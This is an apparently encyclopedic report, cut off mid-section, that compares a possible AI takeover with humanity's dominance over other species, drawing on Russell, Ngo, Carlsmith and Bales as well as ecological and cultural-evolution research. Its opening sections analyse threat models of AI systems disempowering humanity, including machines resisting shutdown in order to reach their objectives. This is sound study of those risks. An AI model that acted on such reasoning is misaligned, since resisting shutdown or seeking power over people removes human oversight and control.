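# Could Advanced AI Shift Power as Much as the Rise of Human Dominance? A Comparison with National Hegemony

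## What the claim says and what "power" means in it

Humans determine the state of the planet and the fate of its other animals more than any other species does. Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could end this dominance. If people build machines that outdo them at planning, invention and persuasion, those machines might gain roughly the power over humans that humans now have over gorillas or chimpanzees. Such a change would go further than the rise of a new leading state. When the United States overtook Britain in the twentieth century, leadership among states, which scholars of international relations call hegemony, passed from one group of humans to another, so humans still made the decisions.

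The idea is older than the electronic computer. In an 1863 newspaper letter, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would succeed humans as the dominant form of life on Earth. In the AI Podcast's *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls that the British mathematician Alan Turing lectured in 1951, once on the radio, about the trouble that machines smarter than people could bring.

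### The species argument

Russell, a professor at Berkeley, gave the modern argument its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reprinted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He asks whether humans could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. He means this as a problem to solve, not a forecast. According to a Cato Institute review, the book also gives a reason to expect trouble, which is that a machine with almost any objective has grounds to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the objective once it is off. Russell's remedy is to build machines that start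 out uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called his version the "second species argument", since humans would end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. At the close of *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) he breaks it into four steps:

1. People will build AIs that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
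2. These AIs will act autonomously in pursuit of long-term, large-scale goals, because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour and the goals will sometimes grow in scope.
3. By default the goals will be misaligned, that is, at odds with what humans want, because human desires are complex and developers have poor tools for shaping the goals of an AI.
4. Misaligned AIs would then gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. How far this happens depends on the pace of AI development, on how transparent and constrained the systems are, and on how well humans cooperate.

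Of the steps in his argument, Ngo is most confident that people will build such machines and least confident that the machines will pursue large, long-term goals. He concedes that his reasoning about goals may rely too heavily on the human case. He notes that humans came to dominate through both intelligence and a relentless drive to survive and thrive. A comparison between species therefore involves drive as well as ability, and evidence that AI systems have the ability does not yet establish that they have the drive.

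In his essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to a single premise. AGIs (machines with general intelligence) would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and he concludes, "That's scary." He warns that this is "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an intuition pump, a story that draws out a hunch without proving it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he had already found the comparison with chimpanzees suggestive but inconclusive, partly because humans will shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He used a six-premise argument instead.

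AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki entry on existential risk, or "x-risk", sets out the basic logic most clearly. The argument is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities, so if another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future and most of the future's value will be lost. AI, on this argument, will be that species. This uses a claim about the past (why humans dominate) to support a claim about AI, and it includes a value judgement. Carlsmith's longer argument has one premise that AI systems would disempower humanity and a separate premise that this would be a catastrophe. Someone could think disempowerment likely and still dispute how bad it would be. Only the disempowerment matters for a comparison of shifts in power.

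### Which machines the argument concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the cognitive work humans do, across most fields. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays. Some writers define the term more strictly. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described AGI as machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans, or all humans together, at almost every cognitive task.

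Carlsmith's 2021 report cites the limits of the brain as a reason to expect AI to exceed human ability. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Software is also far easier to copy and edit than a brain. But these figures compare components, and a faster component does not by itself make a better strategist. They give grounds for thinking that machines can exceed human ability, but do not show by how much they will, or when.

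An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. A chatbot that lists flights to New York is not acting as an agent in this sense; a system that compares fares, pays for a ticket and rebooks after a cancellation is. The distinction matters because the species argument concerns machines that do things. Carlsmith's own argument does not even require AGI. He asks for three properties:

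- advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer power today, such as science, military or business strategy, engineering and persuasion;
- agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans on the basis of a model of the world;
- strategic awareness, which means that the model represents with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power would bring about.

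A system could have all three and still be worse than a person at many other things. The "second species" could also be many systems instead of a single machine, provided they could cooperate and each was better than humans at something different.

### Power-to and power-over

Russell told the senators that his research is about how humans can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". "Power" has two meanings in that sentence, and much confusion about AI comes from switching between them.

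Power-to is the capacity to bring things about, regardless of what that means for anyone else. A surgeon who can remove an appendix has it. The philosopher Peter Morriss helped develop this notion. Power-over, as the political scientist Robert Dahl defined it in 1957, is the ability to get another party to do what it would not otherwise do. A police officer who can make a driver pull over has it. When Russell speaks of maintaining power *over* machines, he means power-over, but when he speaks of the machines becoming "more powerful", the phrase is most naturally read as power-to.

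Bales (2024) shows in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that one argument for human disempowerment is invalid as it stands because it conflates power-to with power-over. The argument holds that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain in power is always another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and computing capacity help with almost any goal. These are forms of power-to, which, unlike power-over, one party can gain without anyone else losing out. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while the patients grow healthy.

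Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, identifies two possible ways to bridge the gap. AI systems might seek power over humans as a means, either to direct human labour or to stop people from shutting them down or building a rival. Or, without commanding anyone, they might take so much land, energy and material, or change the world so thoroughly, that humans could do less than before. Much of what humans do to other species is indirect in this way, as when a farmer drains a marsh where frogs live.

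### Three forms of human disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three ways in which humans could lose power to AI.

Domination is illegitimate power-over, whether or not the holder ever uses it. For example, a tenant whose landlord can evict him on a whim still watches what he says, even if the landlord has been kind for twenty years. Some power-over is legitimate. A basketball coach decides when players train and where they play, but the players have agreed to this and the coach works for their good. Bales leaves largely open what makes power-over illegitimate, though he thinks it plausible that the interests of the people subject to it matter. The answer affects whether hard cases count as domination, such as an AI system that pays people well to work for its own purposes.

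Incapacitation is the loss of power-to in daily life, which is the capacity to find food and shelter, form friendships and build a life worth having. When a dam upstream dries out the river, a fishing village loses its livelihood, even though nobody has given the fishermen any orders.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. A small-scale counterpart is a company town where the firm decides what gets built, which school closes and whether the town survives. A family there may keep its house, wages and friends but have no say in those decisions.

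Humanity could lose power in one of these forms and keep it in another. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. No human goes hungry or takes orders, but humanity has no part in most of what happens. He grants that some people would not call this disempowerment.

Disenfranchisement is the form closest to what the species argument predicts. The last step of Ngo's argument is about control of "humanity's future", and Russell's gorillas have lost control of theirs. In Bales's analysis, whether this would happen to humans depends largely on the scope of the goals that AI systems pursue. A trading system that aims only to advise on one trade within the next minute needs little and so poses little threat. One that aims to make as much money as possible, without limit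 of time or method, has a use for nearly everything. Bales considers the existing arguments that AI systems will have such unbounded goals, and be able to act on them, speculative. He accepts that if these strong assumptions hold, the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong.

### Who would hold the power

Saying that AI will "shift power" leaves open who receives it. Bales distinguishes three quite different possibilities at the start of his paper, then concentrates on one.

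AI systems may hold power over humans. This is the takeover that Russell, Ngo and Carlsmith have in mind, and it is the only outcome in which the comparison with gorillas fully applies.

A few humans, or one state, may use AI to hold power over everyone else. According to the Cato Institute's review, Russell's book also allows that a country that kept advanced AI to itself could outcompete any rival nation or bloc. Ngo lists the centralisation of human economic power as a worry separate from the second species argument. Most people might be thoroughly dominated under such a regime, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because even a single human dictator's whims count as human influence over civilisation. Even in an extreme form, this outcome is more like the rise of an empire than that of a species.

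There may also be no one in control. As AI systems spread into more settings, they could make the world too complex for people to understand or steer, even if no person or machine has seized control. Bales notes that many systems with modest goals might together strip humans of influence without any of them aiming to. Financial markets offer a small precedent in the "flash crashes" mentioned by Transpolitica, which many observers attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another. The damage from these crashes has so far stayed fairly local.

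Some real cases are hard to classify. Russell told the Senate that social media recommender systems, which choose what users see next, have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history. Companies own these systems and profit from them, so the power seems to belong to a few people. But Russell also suspects that the systems make users more extreme as a by-product of maximising clicks, which would be an effect nobody chose. He bases this suspicion on theory and simulation because the companies' secrecy has prevented large-scale tests.

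### Six dimensions for comparing shifts in power

This report uses the same six measures, listed below, to compare the rise of humans, the rise of empires and a possible rise of AI. They were devised to organize this comparison and are not an established framework.

- Scope: how many people and how much of the world the shift affects. Carlsmith's argument concerns the disempowerment of practically all of humanity.
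- Depth: how much the weaker party loses. Bales's three forms help here, since a dominated people may still run its own daily life and an incapacitated one cannot.
- Speed: whether the shift takes years, generations or far longer, and so how much time the weaker party has to respond.
- Reversibility: whether the weaker party can recover. States have often come back from defeat, whereas the disempowerment in Carlsmith's argument is permanent.
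- Dependence of the stronger on the weaker: what the stronger party still needs. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of AI capability. Below it, AI systems are too weak to gain power over humans. Above it, they have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance, so they have less reason to control people, but also one reason fewer to avoid harming them. He leaves open whether the zone exists at all.
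- The weaker party's voice: whether it can object, bargain and make itself understood. Russell supposes that gorillas would complain bitterly about humans if they could speak. A conquered people can petition, strike or revolt. Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to understand humans extremely well, but a party that understands a complaint perfectly may still ignore it.

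## How far human dominance over other species extends

Every version of the species argument assumes that humans dominate the other animals. Ecologists have tried to measure this dominance by weight, by use of land and plant growth, and by the number of species that people exploit. The results are extremely lopsided among mammals, but not across life as a whole.

### Humans and livestock by weight

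Ecologists often compare species by biomass, the combined weight of all living members of a group, because a head count would treat a mouse and a whale alike. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, put wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes, roughly 3 kilograms for each living person, and wild marine mammals at about 40 million. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, while humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and livestock about 630 million. Based on these data, Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) reports that humans make up 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%.

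The figure for humans is 7.95 billion people multiplied by an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included. The total for wild mammals is much harder to estimate. Population estimates exist for only about 6% of land mammal species, though these species make up most of the weight of wild land mammals. Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the rest with a statistical model and therefore give wide ranges, 13 to 38 million tonnes on land and 20 to 80 million at sea. Even at the top of both ranges, wild mammals would make up only about a tenth of all mammal weight. The figures for birds are less certain. One method puts wild birds at 5 million tonnes and another at 24 million, compared with about 30 million tonnes for poultry.

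When all forms of life are counted, humans make up only around 0.01% of the total by weight of carbon. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which they used as their measure because water content varies so much between organisms. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes, bacteria about 70 billion and humans 0.06 billion. Insects, crustaceans and other arthropods together outweigh humans more than fifteen times over. One species of Antarctic krill weighs nearly as much as humanity, and so do the world's termites. Since people don't consider krill or termites dominant in the way humans are, they must mean something other than weight alone by dominance.

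### Land, plant growth and prey

The best-known attempt at a broader measure is by Vitousek, Mooney and colleagues (1997), in *Human Domination of Earth’s Ecosystems*. They concluded that humans live on a "human-dominated planet", on the strength of several separate indicators:

- People had transformed between a third and a half of the land surface.
- They used more than half of the fresh water that was reasonably accessible.
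- They fixed more nitrogen (turned it from an inert gas into forms that plants can use) than all natural sources on land combined.
- They had raised the carbon dioxide in the air from about 280 parts per million before industry to 362. It has since passed 420.
- They had driven as many as a quarter of all bird species to extinction over two thousand years, mostly on oceanic islands.

Vitousek and colleagues conceded that the figure for land is partly "a matter of semantics", since a ploughed field and a lightly grazed savanna are both in some sense transformed. A later measure deals with this by asking how much plant growth people take, wherever they take it. Net primary production is the new plant matter that grows in a year. The human appropriation of it, or HANPP, is the difference between what would grow if nobody used the land and what remains for other species after people have cleared,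 built and harvested:

HANPP = growth lost through land conversion + growth harvested

Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, calculated the share of potential plant growth that people took or prevented in 2020. Without land use, plants would have grown by about 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon. People harvested or destroyed in harvesting 10.3 billion tonnes, and land conversion reduced growth by a further 1.4 billion, so the human share was 19%. It was 68% on cropland, 15% on grazing land and 11% in managed forest. By region, it was 36% in Europe and 14% in North America.

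Fertiliser and irrigation can make a field grow more than the wild vegetation it replaced, and the extra growth counts as a negative loss in this measure. In Asia this effect is so large that land conversion shows a net gain. The human share can therefore hold steady while farming becomes more intensive, even though the chemicals involved harm wildlife. Earlier global estimates were higher, at 25 to 30% according to *Human appropriation of net primary production estimates in the Xinjiang grasslands*. The gap probably reflects differences in method more than a fall in human use, since world harvests have kept growing. All of these estimates put the human share between a fifth and a third of what the land could grow.

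Humans also use an unusually wide range of animals. *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (Darimont, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) analyses International Union for Conservation of Nature records for 46,755 vertebrate species. People kill or capture 14,663 of them, or 31%. Only about 55% of those are used for food. On land, people take almost twice as many species for the pet trade as for food. The records list human use as a threat to 39% of the species people use.

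Darimont and colleagues then compared humans with 19 other predators, each within that predator's own range. Humans exploited between 5 and 300 times as many vertebrate species, or 4 to 122 times as many counting only species used for food. They took every vertebrate species that jaguars eat. The comparison sets all of humanity, including industrial fishing and the pet trade, against one kind of animal at a time. This is a reasonable way to measure humanity's total effect, but it reveals little about humans as hunters. Darimont and colleagues cite an analysis of some 800,000 kills by present-day subsistence hunters that found only 504 prey species, about 3% of the number humans exploit in total. Most of the breadth therefore seems to be recent, the result of industrial technology and global trade.

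### How long it took

Humans had large brains long before they dominated other species. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains within the size range of people today, although the braincase kept changing shape for perhaps another 200,000 years. For most of the time since those early skulls, humans had little detectable effect on other species. The weight of land mammals, in millions of tonnes, gives a rough timeline. The earlier figures come from several studies collected by Our World in Data, and the last row is from Greenspoon and colleagues.

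| Date | Wild land mammals | Humans and livestock |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | about 120 | very little |
| 10,000 years ago | about 90 | very little |
| 1850 | about 50 | about 200 |
| Today | about 20 | about 1,020 |

The prehistoric figures are weak. They are based on a 2008 estimate by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky, who said he had chosen the inputs he thought most reasonable. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored this uncertainty and that past numbers of plant-eaters may have been higher. If they were, wild mammals have declined further than the table suggests, and the total weight of mammals has grown by less.

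According to Bar-On and colleagues, around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 extinct species of large mammal. The losses included mammoths, giant ground sloths and *Diprotodon*, a marsupial about the size of a rhinoceros.

Researchers still dispute what caused the extinctions of large animals. The American geoscientist Paul Martin argued from the 1960s that human hunters were responsible, an idea he called overkill. The best evidence for it is that the extinctions followed the arrival of people. Australia lost most of its largest animals some 40,000 years ago or earlier, and the Americas lost theirs around 13,000 to 11,000 years ago. New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of Polynesian settlement around 1300. A single change in the climate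 cannot explain dates so far apart, and many of the same animals had already survived earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside human hunters, lost fewer.

The case for climate is strongest in North America and northern Eurasia, where the extinctions overlap with abrupt warming and cooling at the end of the last ice age. Human and climatic effects coincided there, so dates alone cannot separate them. Archaeologists have found few sites where people clearly killed these animals, and none for many of the lost species. Defenders of the overkill hypothesis reply that kill sites rarely survive, and that large animals breed so slowly that even light hunting could wipe them out over centuries. Many researchers now accept a mixture of causes that varied by continent. Vitousek and colleagues attribute the disproportionate loss of large mammals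 to hunting, whereas Bar-On and colleagues say only that human activity "contributed".

When human dominance began depends on whether hunting or climate caused most of the extinctions. If it was hunting, small bands with spears could already wipe out whole species, very likely without knowing it, because the declines took many generations and each hunter saw only a small part of them. If it was climate, dominance on a continental scale began much later, with farming.

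**Farming.** People began farming in south-west Asia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and independently in several other regions over the following millennia. Farming let them decide which plants and animals lived on a piece of land. On the figures in the table, the total mass of wild land mammals fell by more between the beginnings of farming and 1850 than in the 90,000 years before. Farmland also replaced forest. Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since before civilisation, though that includes losses during the industrial period.

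**Industry.** Humanity took about 300,000 years to reach one billion people and barely two centuries more to pass eight billion, according to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*. Fossil fuels and synthetic fertiliser fed both the people and their animals. Industrial production of nitrogen fertiliser rose from under 10 million tonnes in 1950 to 80 million in 1990, according to Vitousek and colleagues. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) puts the total weight of wild mammals in 1850, including whales, at about 200 million tonnes, which was close to the combined weight of humans and livestock at the time. Humans and livestock now outweigh wild mammals seventeen to one, so this imbalance developed in less than two centuries.

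Much of the later decline happened at sea. The total mass of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million, largely because of industrial whaling in the mid-twentieth century. Governments banned commercial hunting of the great whales about forty years ago, but the populations have made only a very partial recovery. Extinct species have no survivors to rebuild from, so their loss is less reversible than the defeat of almost any state.

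The long delay between the evolution of large brains and human dominance is a problem for the simplest form of the species argument, in which greater intelligence leads directly to control. Something besides large brains also had to build up first, and explanations of human success differ over what it was.

### What humans do not control

Humans have been most successful against large, slow-breeding animals and far less successful against small, fast-breeding ones. Bacteria began to resist penicillin within a few years of its wide use in the 1940s, and insects have evolved resistance to one insecticide after another. Malaria, a parasite that mosquitoes carry, still kills around 600,000 people a year. Humans have deliberately eradicated only two diseases, smallpox in people and rinderpest in cattle. Most arthropods live without any human management. Spiders alone kill an estimated 400 to 800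 million tons of prey a year (*An estimated 400–800 million tons of prey are annually killed*), at least as much as the weight of all living people.

Human activity also helps some organisms escape human control. Vitousek and colleagues report that a new species established itself in San Francisco Bay every 36 weeks on average from 1850, and every 12 weeks by the 1990s. Many came by accident with trade. Once such a species is breeding successfully, they write, removing it is "difficult and expensive at best". On farms, people decide when pigs breed, what they eat and when they die. But people have also carried the same species to places where it now runs wild, and *Biotic and abiotic factors predicting the global distribution and population density* lists it among the world's hundred most harmful invaders. It damages crops and spreads disease to livestock and people.

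Humans also depend on much of what they alter. When farmers diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, the native fish died out, a major fishery closed, and salt-laden dust blew off the exposed seabed while human disease in the region increased. Drawing on two decades of research, *Biodiversity & Environmental Sustainability amid Human Domination of Global Ecosystems* reports that ecosystems become less productive and less stable as they lose species. Humans depend on some species far more than others. People could not farm without soil bacteria, and many crops need insects to pollinate them, but people could manage without Russell's gorillas.

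### Effects without command

All of these figures measure effects on other species and their surroundings, not whether anyone intended those effects or whether any animal obeyed an order. About 2.4 billion years ago, photosynthesising bacteria added oxygen to the air and probably poisoned much of the life at the time. By the tests that Vitousek and colleagues used, which concern how far a species alters land, air, water and other species, those bacteria arguably dominated the Earth, though they had no plans and gave no commands.

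The same problem affects a newer index from the Weizmann Institute of Science, which multiplies the total weight of a species by the distance it travels in a year. Humans score 40 times as high as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods combined. Ron Milo, whose laboratory devised the index, says it reveals "the true balance of power on Earth". But 65% of the human total comes from travel by car and motorbike, and driving to work is not an exercise of power over other species. The underlying paper, *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, is more cautious, giving an uncertainty of about threefold for wild land animals and acknowledging that the index does not directly measure any ecological process.

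Livestock come closest to being under human command, though figures for their total weight can understate that control. Farmers decide almost everything that happens to cattle, yet cattle are the most successful mammals alive when measured by weight. They make up 38% of all mammal weight, slightly more than humans do. In Bales's terms, human treatment of wild animals has mostly been closer to incapacitation than to domination.

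A large effect also does not show that humans are deliberately directing the change. Refrigerator makers chose chlorofluorocarbons partly because they were not toxic, and scientists discovered only later that these gases were destroying the ozone layer. Governments then agreed to phase them out. Governments have also known about the danger of carbon dioxide for decades, but its concentration is still rising because no single body decides what humanity does. Vitousek and colleagues wrote that "we are changing Earth more rapidly than we are understanding it". A species can evidently determine the fate of most large animals on the planet without choosing to. Whether that should count as political power is a separate question from how much has changed.

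## Why humans became dominant

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for human dominance: individual reasoning ability, cumulative culture (knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent), and cooperation among large numbers of people. Hardly anyone claims that only one of them mattered. Researchers disagree about which of them sets humans apart from other apes and which followed from the others.

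### Intelligence, culture and cooperation

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker and the anthropologist John Tooby emphasise individual reasoning. In their account, other animals have abilities that evolved for particular problems, such as finding food or choosing a mate. Only humans can reason about cause and effect well enough to solve problems that none of their ancestors faced, such as how to trap an unfamiliar animal. The three researchers call this way of living the "cognitive niche". Social learning plays a supporting role by letting others learn with little effort what one person has worked out, so knowledge accumulates.

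Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one of the habitats people occupy, although they accept that the average human probably reasons better than the average chimpanzee. A newcomer to the central Arctic would have to discover what the Inuit learned from their elders: that caribou skins taken in autumn make the best parkas, how to build a snow house with a tunnel that keeps the heat in, how to burn seal fat in a stone lamp without soot, and how to strengthen a short bow by lashing sinew to its back.

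People often use such knowledge without understanding it. In Fiji, women avoid certain toxic sea creatures during pregnancy but give different reasons for the rule. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, repeat an example from Joseph Henrich, who argued for the importance of culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which cooks remove by long soaking and toasting. The amounts that cause slow harm are too small to taste, so a cook who trusted only her own judgement might well skip some of the work.

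Boyd and colleagues also argue that knowledge doesn't accumulate simply because copying is easier than learning for oneself. In the mathematical models they cite, copiers do better than other people while copying is rare, because they benefit from others' discoveries without the effort of making them. Copiers therefore become more common, and more of them copy from other copiers, so when conditions change, more of what they copy is out of date. Copiers stop spreading when they do no better than people who learn for themselves, and by then the population is no better adapted than it was without any copying.

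Culture helps the whole population only if it adds to what people could learn alone. It can do so when people copy only what is too hard to work out themselves, make small improvements to what they inherit, or copy the most successful person. A community can then improve its bows over generations even if nobody in it understands how a bow works. The advantage is mostly speed. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich concede in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals without cultural learning.

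The psychologist Michael Tomasello puts more weight on cooperation. He argues that other primates evolved their social skills mainly to compete, whereas humans evolved to pursue shared goals, and that complex tools, symbols and institutions grew out of this. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces cumulative culture to hunter-gatherers' habit of sharing camps with unrelated people and moving between camps often, which lets ideas spread far beyond the family that had them. Cooperation also turns knowledge into power, since one person who knows how to build a ship cannot build and sail a fleet. But cooperation in large numbers is not enough for dominance, since ants also cooperate in colonies of millions.

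### Stranded explorers and lost tools

Some of the best-known evidence for the importance of culture comes from intelligent explorers who lacked the right knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two well-equipped ships to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them near King William Island for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit have raised children in that region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the Netsilik, the local Inuit, to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

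The comparison is suggestive, but the two expeditions differed in more than their willingness to learn. Amundsen had six companions, while Franklin's officers had more than a hundred men to feed in a place where the Netsilik lived in small groups. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened the British crew. Disasters attract more attention than cases where stranded people coped, so a list of famous failures is a biased sample. Amundsen also needed a human mind to learn what the Netsilik taught him. Boyd and colleagues point out that people have tried hard to raise chimpanzees as humans, without success. The explorers' fate is good evidence that intelligence cannot replace inherited knowledge within a year or two, but much weaker evidence about what intelligent people could work out over centuries.

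Losses of technology show what happens to a population when knowledge disappears. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about forty years afterwards the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They remembered these things but could not make them, and their numbers fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the missing tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and their population grew. The quick adoption shows that the tools were still useful, which makes this a stronger case than Franklin's.

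Tasmania is the most disputed case. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia some 10,000 years ago or earlier, and its people's tools gradually became simpler. In 2004 Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled toolmaker. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population produces more of these lucky improvements. The average change in skill per generation is

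change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, N is the number of people learning and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill declines if the population is too small for the difficulty of the task. If α is five times β, about 80 people are enough to maintain the skill, but if it is eight times β, it takes about 1,700. Complex tools would therefore disappear first from a small, isolated population.

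Critics reply that Tasmanians may have given up some tools because other food gave them more for their effort. If so, they had not lost anything they needed. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that the models' results also depend on how complexity is defined. Population size mattered much less when they replaced the usual definition with that of the economist Herbert Simon, which concerns how the parts of a thing interact. They add that the available evidence is not enough to show which definition is right.

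Data from other societies are mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) examined 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools for getting food. But *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* calls the general link "highly debated" and notes that it may hold better for food producers than for hunter-gatherers.

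Laboratory studies have not resolved the question either. The psychologist Michael Muthukrishna had people pass difficult skills, such as knot-tying, down a series of "generations". According to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, skills improved much more when each learner could watch five people from the previous generation rather than one. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found that when people built paper planes, the smaller populations made the greatest gains in flight distance.

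How people are connected may matter as much as how many there are. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple learning programs design virtual artefacts. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and they did best when they were large and only partly connected. The results support both the intelligence and the culture explanations, since groups accumulated improvements and the human participants' reasoning played an important part in producing them.

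### Comparing children with other apes

Studies of human groups cannot show what humans have that other apes lack. To investigate this, Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved. Six were social, such as copying a solution or understanding what someone was trying to do. The children should have done better on both kinds if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have evolved special skills for learning from others. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

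| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results supported the social-learning hypothesis and gave no support to general intelligence. But the children did better than the chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks. The two groups tied on causality overall only because 74% of the chimpanzees managed to fetch a reward with a stick, compared with 23% of the children. Without that trial, the children would have scored about 80% on causality and the chimpanzees about 63%. Herrmann and colleagues recognise this pattern and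 allow that humans may be specialised in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would be closer to the intelligence explanation.

The researchers also compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. They chose young children to measure abilities that schooling had not yet shaped, so the tie reveals little about adults. Later studies raise doubts about how sensitive the tests are. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons scored about as well as the apes had, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If these tasks cannot distinguish an ape from a monkey or a raven, they may also miss differences in reasoning between apes and humans.

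*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested whether groups could build on their own earlier solutions. The researchers gave a puzzle box to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The box had three stages, involving doors, buttons and a dial, and each released a better reward than the one before. Kevin Laland, one of the researchers, said in a *Science* podcast that five of the eight groups of children showed evidence of cumulative culture, despite having less time with the box than the animals had (quoted in CBS News, *Why chimps didn't invent computers*). One female chimpanzee reached the highest stage, but no others learned it from her. Trained chimpanzee demonstrators did not seem to help either.

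Dean and colleagues found that the children's success correlated with teaching, imitation and sharing, which they did not see in the animals. This correlation fits Tomasello's view that cooperation comes first but does not establish it. National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* quotes the primatologist Victoria Horner, who wondered whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets. She thought cumulative culture was extremely rare in other species but that the data did not rule it out in chimpanzees.

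The original experiment also did not test what children could do alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* reports such a test, in which children reached the final stage without help. The box results still show that children spread solutions among themselves far better than chimpanzees or capuchins do, but they no longer show that children together reached a solution that no child could reach alone, as the definition of cumulative culture requires.

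### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn

Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged the view, held by many researchers until recently, that only humans can learn from others a skill they could not invent themselves. On this view, each wild chimpanzee that cracks nuts or fishes for termites has more or less reinvented the method, perhaps after seeing where others find food.

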